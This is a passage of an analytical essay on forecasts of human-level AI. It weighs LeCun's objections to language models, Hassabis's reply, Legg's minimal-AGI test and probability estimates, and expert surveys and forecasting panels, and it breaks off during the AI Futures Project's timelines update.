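LeCun also argues that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. They write one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Let *e* be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of acceptable ones. If these errors are independent, and an answer that has gone wrong never recovers, the chance that *n* tokens are all right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With one error per thousand tokens, this gives:

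| Length of answer | Chance that it is still acceptable |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% |

To get even half of its 10,000-token answers right, a model could make no more than about one error per 14,000 tokens. If the formula held, it would be a very strong objection to the claim that an AI could work alone for days.

LeCun himself told Fridman that the independence of errors is "a very strong assumption". Most tokens are easy, such as the end of a common word, and errors are likely to cluster where the problem is hard. At one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer contains one error on average. If errors are independent, 37% of such answers contain no error, but if errors come ten at a time, in one answer out of ten, 90% contain none.

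The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. A language model can correct an earlier mistake because its earlier text is part of its input. Suppose that an answer that has gone off track has a chance *r* of getting back at each token. As the answer gets longer, the chance of being on track at any given point then settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*), which is 91% if *e* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.01. The exponential collapse in LeCun's formula requires *r* to be exactly zero. However, nobody has measured *r* in this simple form, and a mistake that the model doesn't correct can still ruin everything built on it.

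Developers have also added ways to catch errors outside the model. LeCun and Manyika discuss systems in which the language model writes many candidate answers and a second network rates them and picks the best. LeCun accepts that this is a kind of search, and that a computer can run and check programs and mathematical proofs. If one attempt succeeds 37% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 99%, and a perfect checker would find it. He responds that such systems are "no longer pure LLMs". That may be a fair description, but the error argument then applies to a kind of system that companies no longer rely on for hard problems, and the forecasters never promised that a pure LLM would become AGI.

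LeCun made a related complaint in 2024 that has held up less well. He pointed out that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do more computation on a harder question only by writing a longer answer. Developers have since trained models to write pages of working before the final answer, which has made them much better at maths and programming. According to the error formula, the extra length should have made them worse. METR's results don't fit the formula either. If failures occurred at a constant rate, a model that completes half of the tasks of a given length would complete about 6% of tasks four times as long, but the curve METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 31%.

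LeCun has a better version of this argument, which doesn't depend on the formula. He guesses that training on good answers can cover perhaps 80% of the questions people ask. The rest, he argues, form a "long tail" of unusual questions that no company can cover, and on these a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly produce nonsense. He told Fridman that a string of random characters could throw a model off, and so could replacing a few words of a question with their equivalents in another language. Fridman asked what fraction of likely prompts would break a model, and LeCun didn't give a number. The answer depends on how well a model handles questions unlike the examples it was trained on. If it handles them badly, the tail is a permanent obstacle, and a company that fixes one failure will keep running into others.

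### Models that predict what an action will do

LeCun now spends all his working time on a different weakness: he thinks language models can't plan because they can't predict the consequences of actions. A world model is meant to supply those predictions. If *s*(*t*) is the state of the world at time *t* and *a*(*t*) is an action that the system considers, the model is a learned function *f* that gives the next state:

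*s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*))

The system then plans by search. It tries out sequences of actions inside the model, compares each predicted end state with its goal, and carries out the sequence that comes closest. A person clearing a table does this without noticing. They can predict, without trying it, that pulling out the bottom plate will topple the stack, so they start at the top.

An AI agent built on a language model produces its next action the same way it produces any other text. LeCun objects that almost none of these agents can predict what their actions will do. He called acting without such predictions a "very bad way to produce an action" and possibly a dangerous one, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Two months earlier, at a summit in India, he went further and said that agents "cannot exist" without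 the ability to predict the effects of their actions and that LLMs lack it, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

Taken literally, that claim is wrong, because agents built on language models already complete programming jobs that take a skilled person many hours. They may predict consequences well enough in words, or they may often not need to, since a programming agent can run its code, see what breaks and undo the change. LeCun's argument therefore has more force for robots, which can't undo dropping a plate, and for irreversible steps such as wiping a database, than for most work at a computer.

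LeCun has good reasons to think the training method behind language models won't carry over to video. A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, so it can give each a probability. Even a small colour image, 256 by 256 pixels, has about 10^473,000 possible versions, and no one knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over that many frames. Much of the detail is also impossible to predict. When a camera pans across a room, a viewer can expect more wall and floor, but can't know the pattern of a carpet that hasn't come into view. LeCun said in 2024 that his laboratory had spent about ten years trying to train systems on images and video by having them predict missing pixels, and called the effort "a complete failure".

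His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes its predictions in an abstract representation. Training works like this:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns an incomplete input into a list of numbers *x*. The input might be a picture with patches removed or the first part of a video.
2. An encoder, usually identical, turns the full input into another list *y*.
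3. A second network, the predictor, guesses *y* from *x*. In a world model it also receives the action.
4. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the gap between the guess and *y*.

Because the system never has to redraw the carpet, the encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable and keep what helps prediction, such as where the table is and which way the ball is moving. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without using the positions of individual molecules. He proposes stacking several such layers, with the higher ones discarding more detail and predicting further ahead.

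This training can easily go wrong. If the encoder produces the same numbers for every input, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing, which LeCun calls collapse. Designers have to prevent this by also training the encoder to keep as much information about the input as possible. An older method, contrastive learning, also trains the system on mismatched examples and penalises it for treating them as a match.

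The failure of pixel prediction is real evidence about learning from video, and LeCun's own team produced much of it, but it doesn't show that a system needs video to do legal research or mathematics. No one has shown that JEPA leads to human-level AI, either. In 2024 LeCun described V-JEPA, a version for video, as a first step and said that a few breakthroughs were still needed.

LeCun says that high-level common sense has to rest on low-level common sense, which language models lack. This claim matters most for short forecasts because, if he's right, a system that doesn't understand physical objects such as plates will eventually fail at office work too. But his own concessions make the claim harder to believe. In 2024 he said that language models "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan". In February 2026 he called them strong in code, maths and law, where language supports reasoning.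 In Seoul that October he said that today's AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. These exceptions suggest that a system can get very far in some kinds of reasoning without knowing how to clear a table, and they cover much of the work of building AI.

### Adam Brown's defence of language models

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, argued the opposite in the debate that The Decoder reported. He compared training language models to evolution, which has produced very complex creatures by following the simple rule of leaving as many offspring as possible. Predicting the next token is also a simple rule, and Brown thinks it can lead to something that deserves to be called understanding at a large enough scale.

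The analogy rebuts the argument that a system trained only to guess the next word must be shallow, but it does little to support a short timeline. Evolution took billions of years, and it worked on animals that had to find food in the physical world, as LeCun would point out.

Brown's evidence from mathematics is stronger. He pointed out that models solve problems from the Mathematical Olympiad, an international contest for school students, that were not in their training data. In 2024 LeCun had said that a model trained to cover every kind of question would end up as a "giant lookup table", but a lookup table can only answer questions that were put in it. Researchers have also found pathways inside these networks that carry out calculations, although no one programmed them in. If training on text can produce pathways for arithmetic, it might also produce some for predicting how a situation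 will develop. Brown saw no sign that improvement was levelling off.

LeCun answered that there are still no robots that can clear the dinner table or fill the dishwasher. Chores and Olympiad problems are different kinds of task, and each man had good evidence only about the kind he cared about. Brown's confidence in language models also didn't mean he agreed with Musk on dates. The one forecast The Decoder reports from Brown is for machine consciousness, around 2036 if progress keeps its current pace.

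### Whether intelligence can be general

LeCun's last objection, which Hassabis disputed, is that there is no such thing as general intelligence. LeCun says people feel general only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to understand. Evolution gave them the abilities that helped them survive, and computers easily beat them at route planning, solving equations and chess. People play chess badly enough to lose to a $30 gadget, because the game requires a fast search through a huge tree of possible moves and human memory is too small for that.

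Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would be good at every possible problem. He accepts that no real system can be universal, and mentions the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that learns well in one world must do badly in some others. In his view, the brain is general because its design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares it to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. In response to the chess example, he said it is less interesting that people play chess imperfectly than that brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

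Hassabis is right that "general" normally means broad. We call a doctor a general practitioner even though she can't treat every disease. LeCun is right that human abilities are a particular selection, as Hassabis concedes. The weakest part of Hassabis's reply is his appeal to the Turing machine. Given unlimited memory, the processor in a cheap laptop can also carry out any computation, but that has no bearing on how quickly a system learns or how much data it needs. The invention of chess is a much better example because people mastered something that evolution never prepared them for.

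LeCun told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills plus the ability to learn new ones efficiently, and that it can't be ranked on a single scale. On this view, a forecast such as "smarter than any human" is too vague to check, because a machine can be far ahead of people at some skills and behind at others. He also thinks efficient learning is the weakest point of today's models.

None of this affects the date. Anyone who finds the term AGI confused can ask when human-level AI will arrive instead.

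### LeCun's own dates

LeCun has answered that question several times, usually with a best case and a warning that the truth is likely to be worse.

| When he spoke | What he said | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | "at least a decade and probably much more" | 2034 at the earliest |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years at the most optimistic, perhaps 20 or more | The end of 2030 at the earliest, perhaps 2045 or later |
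| April 2026 | At the very best, convincingly "on a good path" within five years, but not there yet | After April 2031 |

His earliest date moved forward by more than three years between March 2024 and December 2025, and then back by a few months. These were spoken answers, so the small differences probably mean little. He has consistently expected unforeseen obstacles. At Brown University he said that throughout its 70 years AI had always turned out to be harder than people thought, and he told Fridman that he had been hearing for 12 to 15 years that AGI was just around the corner. According to The Information Bottleneck, he also thinks that the next hard step is an AI as intelligent as a dog, and that getting from there to human level is easier.

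In December 2025, Hassabis gave the same range of five to ten years as his estimate, while LeCun considered it the best case. Their dates were closer than their disagreement suggests. Hassabis has since shortened his estimate to two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

"Delusion" is a strong word for LeCun to use, since his own best case was five years. It makes sense only if language models can't lead to human-level AI, because researchers would then have to invent something new, make it work and build it at scale, which would take far longer than two years. His evidence that language models can't get there is fairly good for driving and housework but much weaker for work on a computer. His dates are also for a machine that can do both physical and computer work. If Musk's forecast for "anything digital" came true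 at the end of 2027 but robots still couldn't fill a dishwasher, LeCun's date for human-level AI could still be right. That defence doesn't work against Amodei's forecast, because his powerful AI doesn't need a body. If a data centre full of AI systems as capable as Nobel-level researchers appeared in the next few years, LeCun would have been wrong about that forecast, even if robots still couldn't do housework.

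## Legg's even odds on minimal AGI by 2028

Shane Legg was forecasting human-level AI before DeepMind existed. His forecast is easier to examine than Musk's or Amodei's because he gives a probability and has described a test for whether minimal AGI has been achieved.

### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Legg's scale runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). On the Google DeepMind podcast, he explained why he sets the threshold for minimal AGI at the cognitive tasks people can typically do. With a lower threshold, a system could count as AGI while failing at things we expect of almost anyone. Many people would not meet a much higher one, even though we normally credit people with general intelligence.

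Legg distinguishes full AGI from minimal AGI because exceptional achievement may need different methods from ordinary competence. Developers who have built a machine that can plan a holiday and learn a new card game may not know how to build one that can find the successor to quantum theory.

ASI is the vaguest of the three. Legg says that he has tried several times to define it and that every attempt had a significant problem. Roughly, he means a system as general as an AGI but far more capable than any human. He expects it mainly because of how a brain compares with a data centre:

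| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About a million |
| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300,000 kilometres a second | 10 million |

These figures are a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the upper limit, but they are not enough to estimate how much intelligence the extra hardware would add. In an emailed interview around 2011, Legg acknowledged that even the best possible algorithms might get sharply diminishing returns from more computing power.

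Minimal AGI is a much more modest event than the arrival of Amodei's powerful AI. Legg says minimal AGI "doesn't necessarily revolutionize the world", since the typical person doesn't either. He expects AI to take on more paid work over the next few years, unevenly, so that a project that once needed 100 software engineers might need 20. Amodei's powerful AI is much closer to Legg's full AGI, which Legg expects three to six years after minimal AGI. His forecast for comparable AI is therefore several years later than Amodei's.

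### Why Legg expects it soon

Legg's reasons have changed more than his predicted dates. In 2001 he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and came to believe its claims that computing power and the world's data would grow exponentially for at least a few decades. In an interview quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023), he explained that he expected this growth to give researchers a strong incentive to find algorithms that could exploit it. Legg accepted this argument, which doesn't depend on any particular kind of AI, long before useful chatbots existed.

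By December 2009, Legg thought computing power was no longer the obstacle and the open question was the algorithms. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) looked to neuroscience for hints. Researchers had found that the brain does something like temporal difference learning, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the learner corrects each prediction of future reward using the better-informed prediction it makes a moment later. Legg took this as a sign that reinforcement learning belonged in a working AGI. He called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack". He guessed that within ten years, artificial networks that modelled their input at several levels of abstraction would be good enough to take its place.

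This was a fairly good guess about the components, since today's leading systems combine a network of this kind with reinforcement learning. But their developers built them mostly by scaling up text prediction, and the neuroscience Legg was reading played a smaller part than he expected.

In October 2023 Legg singled out a kind of memory that language models lack. *Shane Legg's Vision* (Losey, 2023) quotes him explaining that these models learn in two ways. They learn immediately from the text in front of them, which he compared to a person's working memory, and slowly over trillions of tokens in training, which he compared to changes in the synapses of the cortex. People also have an intermediate kind of memory, which lets them hear a name once and remember it the next day. Legg saw "relatively clear paths forward" for this and most other shortcomings.

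On the podcast two years later he described one such path. The AI would put new information in a searchable store, and a second process would gradually train that information into the underlying model. He expects other problems to be simpler to fix. He thinks more data of the right kind can fix weaknesses in visual reasoning, such as the trouble models had counting the lines that meet at one point of a diagram.

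Legg therefore sees the remaining gaps as separate problems, each with a plausible method for solving it. This seems right for visual reasoning. It fits learning on the job less well. He called that ability missing in 2023 and again in 2025, and Hassabis still listed it among the unsolved problems in April 2026, according to Tom's Guide. Several years without a full solution are a reason to be less sure that two more will be enough, though they don't show that the problem can't be solved. Legg also said there was quite a long tail of cognitive tasks on which AI was still below human performance, and his own test requires AI to reach that level on all of them.

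### A test in two stages

The first stage is a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the examiners know how well people typically do. The system has to pass every one, because Legg doesn't consider a system with even one gap general enough. When Hannah Fry, the podcast's host, mentioned a rival test in which an AI has to turn a small sum into a million dollars, he objected that a trading program might pass it and be unable to do anything else.

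Passing the first stage isn't enough, because developers can train a system for any fixed list of tasks. Legg also said, in the interview that IBTimes UK quotes, "You'll never have a complete set of everything that people can do." In the second stage, a team of people gets a month or two, possibly longer, to search for a failure. They may look inside the system and do anything else they like. The system fails if they find any cognitive task that people can typically do and it can't. Otherwise, Legg would say that for most practical purposes AGI has arrived.

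The second stage is the better of the two. Critics can always find something a model gets wrong, so this stage makes the search for failures part of the test and sets a deadline for it. But Legg described the test in only a couple of minutes, and he left open several choices that could change the date of minimal AGI by years.

He didn't say what share of people must be able to do a task before it counts as typical. Reading a bus timetable probably counts, but following a legal contract may not. He also didn't say how reliable the system must be. Suppose a person has a 99.9% chance of success on each of 1,000 easy tasks, and errors are independent. The chance of completing all 1,000 without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If one error meant failure, most people would fail a test of ordinary human ability, so the examiners have to allow some errors, and the result depends heavily on how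 many they allow.

Letting testers see inside the system creates a related problem. Researchers who can see a network's parameters can often calculate a tiny change to a photograph that people don't notice but that makes the network misidentify what's in it. People can typically still recognise a cat in such a photograph, so on a literal reading this failure disqualifies the system. Legg might reply that the change is an unfair trick, like showing a person an optical illusion, but he would then need a rule for which tricks are fair. Without one, minimal AGI requires extraordinary robustness along with only ordinary ability, and a system could do original mathematics for years before it qualified.

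A short search can also make the test too easy. A team with a 10% chance of finding a weakness each week will miss it 43% of the time in eight weeks (0.9^8), but about 6% of the time in six months. Some abilities also take longer than two months to show. Legg's example of continual learning is a new employee who becomes good at a job over time, and examiners can't watch a system do a year of that in eight weeks unless they find a way to speed up the job.

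The test covers only cognitive tasks, so it excludes physical skill, but the line between the two is not always clear. Learning to drive, which LeCun would certainly want to include, takes judgment as well as turning the wheel. Legg suggested, as a rule of thumb for jobs, that work is very much cognitive if a person can do all of it remotely with an ordinary laptop, including its camera and microphone. Under the same rule, the test could include explaining over a video call how to unload a dishwasher safely, but not unloading it. A system without any practical understanding of objects might well fail at the explanation, so part of LeCun's objection would still apply to a test without robots.

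### The forecasts from 2009 to 2025

For about ten years before the 2009 post, Legg had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In the post he tried to be more precise. His most likely year, the mode, was still about 2025. His expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible dates, was 2028 because he also gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

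Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future of AI, objected in the comments that this range was too narrow. He argued that other people with similar knowledge would give very different dates, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong before he could be so sure. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed strongly. Legg answered that few people followed both AI and theoretical neuroscience, and that the ones he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted they were a biased sample. Shulman's argument was stronger, because agreement among a few acquaintances with the same interests is weak evidence for 90% confidence about an event decades away.

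In the emailed interview, Legg gave a much wider spread, with a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided no catastrophe intervened. On 31 December 2011, he wrote that his forecast was unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". A log-normal distribution is a lopsided curve that rises fairly quickly to its peak and then falls slowly, so it suits an event that can't happen in the past but might happen very late.

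In the same post, Legg also predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. At the end of 2019, separate learned systems had each of these abilities, but no known system combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, using a single network to chat, caption images, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it didn't process sound. As written, the forecast was wrong by more than two years, but Legg was right about the direction of research at a time when most of the field worked on narrow systems.

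Legg's 2009 post also made a more accurate forecast about hardware, predicting that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest that year, reached about 4.4 × 10^17 on the usual benchmark, and America's Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. Legg was about two years early here too, but two errors in the same direction are too few to establish a bias.

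### What the 2011 curve says today

Fry introduced the 2028 forecast on the podcast by praising Legg for having stayed "incredibly consistent" for over a decade. Legg has repeated the number, but giving the same odds as 2028 approaches implies growing confidence that AGI is near. Similarly, a forecaster who on Monday gives even odds of rain by Friday, and gives the same odds on Thursday night after four dry days, has become more confident that rain is coming soon.

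Legg's 2011 curve is precise enough to show how large this effect is. Let *T* be the number of years from the end of 2011 until human-level AI arrives, and read "2028" and "2025" as the ends of those years. The mean of *T* is then 17 and the mode is 14. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of *T* follows a bell curve with some centre μ and spread σ, and

- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)
- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
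- median = e^μ

Dividing the mean by the mode gives 17/14 = e^(3σ²/2), so σ² is about 0.129 and σ is about 0.36. The median is 17 × e^(−σ²/2), or 15.9 years, which falls near the end of 2027. (Legg told Fry that his even odds were on his blog in 2009. What he published there was a mean of 2028, but the median is close enough that this hardly matters.)

On this curve there was a 36% chance of arrival by the end of 2025 and a 57% chance by the end of 2028. AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025, so we discard the first 36% and rescale what remains:

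(0.57 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.33

The old forecast therefore gives a 33% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, or 23% if "by 2028" means before the year begins. The table shows the same calculation for each date on which Legg restated or changed his odds.

| Date | 2011 curve: by the end of 2028 | 2011 curve: before 2028 begins | What Legg said |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 46% | 38% | 50% |
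| December 2025 | 33% | 23% | 50% |
| September 2026 | 27% | 16% | Still "comfortable" with 50% |
| November 2026 | 25% | 14% | 65%, as reported |

In December 2025, then, Legg's estimate was well above his old forecast. To move from 33% to 50%, he needed evidence about twice as likely to appear if AGI was coming by the end of 2028 as if it wasn't. The rise of language models since 2011 could easily be evidence that strong, so his 50% is reasonable. But it reflects a new judgment about recent progress, so he can't defend it just by pointing out that he has said it since 2009.

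The calculation assumes that "human-level AI" in 2011 and "minimal AGI" in 2025 mean the same thing. If Legg has since adopted an easier target, he could have stayed at 50% with less new evidence, or none. The calculation also treats the absence of AGI as the only thing learned since 2011, and it takes his curve literally, which he may never have intended. Other readings of his forecast still put the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 well below 50%. His emailed answers fit a wider log-normal curve, with a σ of about 0.67, which gives 19%. Reading his years as midpoints on the original curve gives 35%.

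### The change in November 2026

Legg held to his odds for most of 2026. In September he told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved, despite claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI, as reported in CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026). Legg had himself predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came.

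On 25 November, Legg brought his forecast forward, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, and the magazine linked the change to that month's run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics.

The best established of these results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, and the organisation that develops Lean certified it the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still lists the problem as open. An AI-assisted theory of quantum gravity appeared on the day Legg changed his forecast, but it is unverified and physicists are contesting it.

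Even if all these results hold up, they are odd evidence for minimal AGI. A system reaches that level when its weakest ordinary ability is good enough, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would demonstrate its strongest. The results could still affect the date indirectly, because AI that can do original mathematics may also help researchers fix its weaknesses in memory or vision. Legg may have had this in mind, or he may have seen progress inside Google DeepMind that outsiders haven't. Moving from the 2011 curve to his new number would require evidence that favours early arrival by more than five to one.

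### How far this answers LeCun

Legg's best guess of about two years puts him among the people LeCun was attacking, but much of LeCun's criticism does not apply to him, because Legg's minimal AGI doesn't have to be able to clear a table or drive a car. It is also hard to call Legg deluded when he gives minimal AGI only even odds of arriving by 2028. In 2023 he said he was "not going to be surprised" if AGI had not arrived by then.

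Legg also concedes part of LeCun's argument. He told Fry that continual learning will take changes to algorithms and architecture, not just more data. But he expects smaller changes than LeCun does. Legg expects to add a memory to systems much like the present ones, while LeCun thinks researchers have to replace the foundation of those systems. In 2009, Legg's forecast could have come true even if any one method failed, because there was time to find another. With two years left, there almost certainly isn't, so a forecast originally based on computing power now depends on something close to today's models.

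Legg and LeCun also disagree more about timing than they did before. If Legg's 65% is the chance of minimal AGI by the end of 2028, and the monthly chance of arrival stays constant until then, it implies about a 41% chance by 15 December 2027, when the two-year forecasts that LeCun mocked end. If the 65% covers only the period to the start of 2028, the chance by 15 December 2027 is about 63%. LeCun's own estimate would be close to zero.

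## Later dates from surveys, forecasting panels and other researchers

Many forecasters who expect AGI, including the head of Legg's company and thousands of AI researchers, give later dates than Legg. Some also give dates later than LeCun's best case of five years. Their dates range from about 2030 to the next century, partly because the forecasters are answering different questions.

### One or two breakthroughs short

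At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said that the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" AGI. He forecast AGI in five to ten years and, by Kahn's account, also gave it a 50% chance "within the decade". The two forecasts are consistent if he meant within ten years, but they conflict if he meant by the end of 2030, because five years from that January is 2031.

His target is close to what Legg calls full AGI. Hassabis wants a system with every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs, and he listed what was missing:

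- learning from just a few examples
- learning continuously
- better long-term memory
- better reasoning and planning

He also wants AI to come up with important conjectures of its own, which he considers much harder than proving someone else's. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't meet that requirement even if it's correct, because the conjecture was Riemann's.

In May Hassabis told Google's developer conference that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). This can be consistent with the longer-sounding timeline he gave at Davos in January, because someone who gives AGI even odds by 2036 could easily give it a 20% chance by 2031 and so call it possible within five years. The two or three years that Tom's Guide reported are much harder to reconcile with what he said at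 Davos.

Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, also thinks AI still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. He added that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. Researchers seem to raise their standard for AGI as they get used to what models can do, so a forecast made in 2019 might already have come true by its author's original standard.

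Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving software team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, a later date than Hassabis reached by much the same method. By AGI he meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. AI agents couldn't yet learn continually or use a computer well enough to replace an employee, and he judged from some 15 years in the field that fixing such problems would take about ten more.

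Karpathy's experience at Tesla gave him a reason to distrust impressive demonstrations. In his view, each extra "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work, so a team that needs two years to reach 90% reliability would need about two more to reach 99% and another two to reach 99.9%. This is a sensible warning about products, but it's less clear that it applies to AGI, because people don't do most office work with 99.9% reliability either.

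Neither man calculated his date. A researcher can list the missing abilities fairly well and still have little idea how long each will take to develop, especially if one of them needs a breakthrough.

### If researchers have to start again

If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, AGI would arrive much later. Nobody knows what method would replace them, so there is no way to predict how long finding it would take.

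The history of language models gives a rough idea of how long a new method might take to develop once someone has found it. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018. Eight years and hundreds of billions of dollars later, language models have clearly met few of the definitions of AGI used in this debate. If someone found the right replacement tomorrow and it also needed eight years, AGI would come at the end of 2034. This estimate is optimistic, since language models did not succeed in that time.

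The same history can also support the opposite view. In 2018, hardly anyone would have believed that an approach described in a paper or two would lead within seven years to systems that solve Olympiad problems. Researchers working on a new method now would also start with far more computing power and better tools than they had then, although some of those tools are tuned to language models.

A larger weakness is that the argument assumes language models are a dead end. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of this, but would give AGI even odds by the end of 2034 if it's wrong. The overall chance by then is at least 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, even if no replacement could arrive in time. To get the figure down to 1%, the forecaster would have to be 98% sure that language models are a dead end. Arguments about how slowly new methods develop can't justify that confidence.

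### A gap of 69 years from one survey

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. In autumn 2023, 2,778 of them responded. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is the stricter of the two definitions of high-level machine intelligence. The forecast a year earlier was 2060, and a later AI Impacts survey reportedly gave 2042.

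The 2023 survey also asked about "full automation of labor", for which the date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues report both dates correctly but wrongly attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), asked when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

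Given that instruction, the two dates are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than 2047, but the researchers put it 69 years later. They may have pictured a list of separate skills when they read "tasks", and surgeons and teachers when they read "occupations". Whatever the reason, the researchers did not hold 2047 as a settled belief. Sarma and colleagues note that even with a single definition, the framing of the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, a survey can ask for the chance of AGI by a given year, or for the year in which the chance reaches 50%.

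The answers are also two years older than the paper, which appeared in a journal in October 2025. Sarma and colleagues still described the survey in early 2026 as the most recent large one. The respondents hadn't seen models that write pages of reasoning before they answer, or agents that can complete hours of programming.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute surveys every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel answered a question about AGI.

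The question requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same post instead defines the target as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Both standards are far higher than Legg's minimal AGI, which is measured against a typical person.

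The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. News reports can easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall forecast:

| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
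|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This is only approximate, since the medians of two separate answers don't multiply exactly.

Panellists were also forecasting one another's opinions, because the institute chose to let a majority of the panel decide whether AGI exists. If experts are slow to agree, the date they were forecasting would be later than the arrival of AGI. An earlier question of this kind caused a mistake, and the institute revised its first report and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* after critics objected to how it had presented the answers. A panellist who is certain that AI progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer "25%" to a question about the panel's views, despite seeing no chance of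 rapid progress.

A single median also hides how uncertain the panel is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the experts' early forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement among experts. Asking more experts would make the median more precise without reducing the typical expert's uncertainty.

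The panel's answers about METR's time horizons help to explain its late dates. The best measured model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030. That takes about 2.4 doublings:

log₂(8/1.5) ≈ 2.4

A model would reach that horizon in early 2027 if horizons doubled every four months, or in autumn 2027 at the older pace of seven months. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a doubling every eight to 13 months. Reaching it only in 2030 would require a doubling every 18 to 23 months.

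So the experts expected the trend to slow sharply and almost immediately. But by 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had already measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year. If their AGI dates assume the same slowdown, those dates are probably too late.

### A group that no longer belongs here

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during that year. For much of 2026, its authors nevertheless gave later dates. Their main milestone was the "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these forecasts:

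| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
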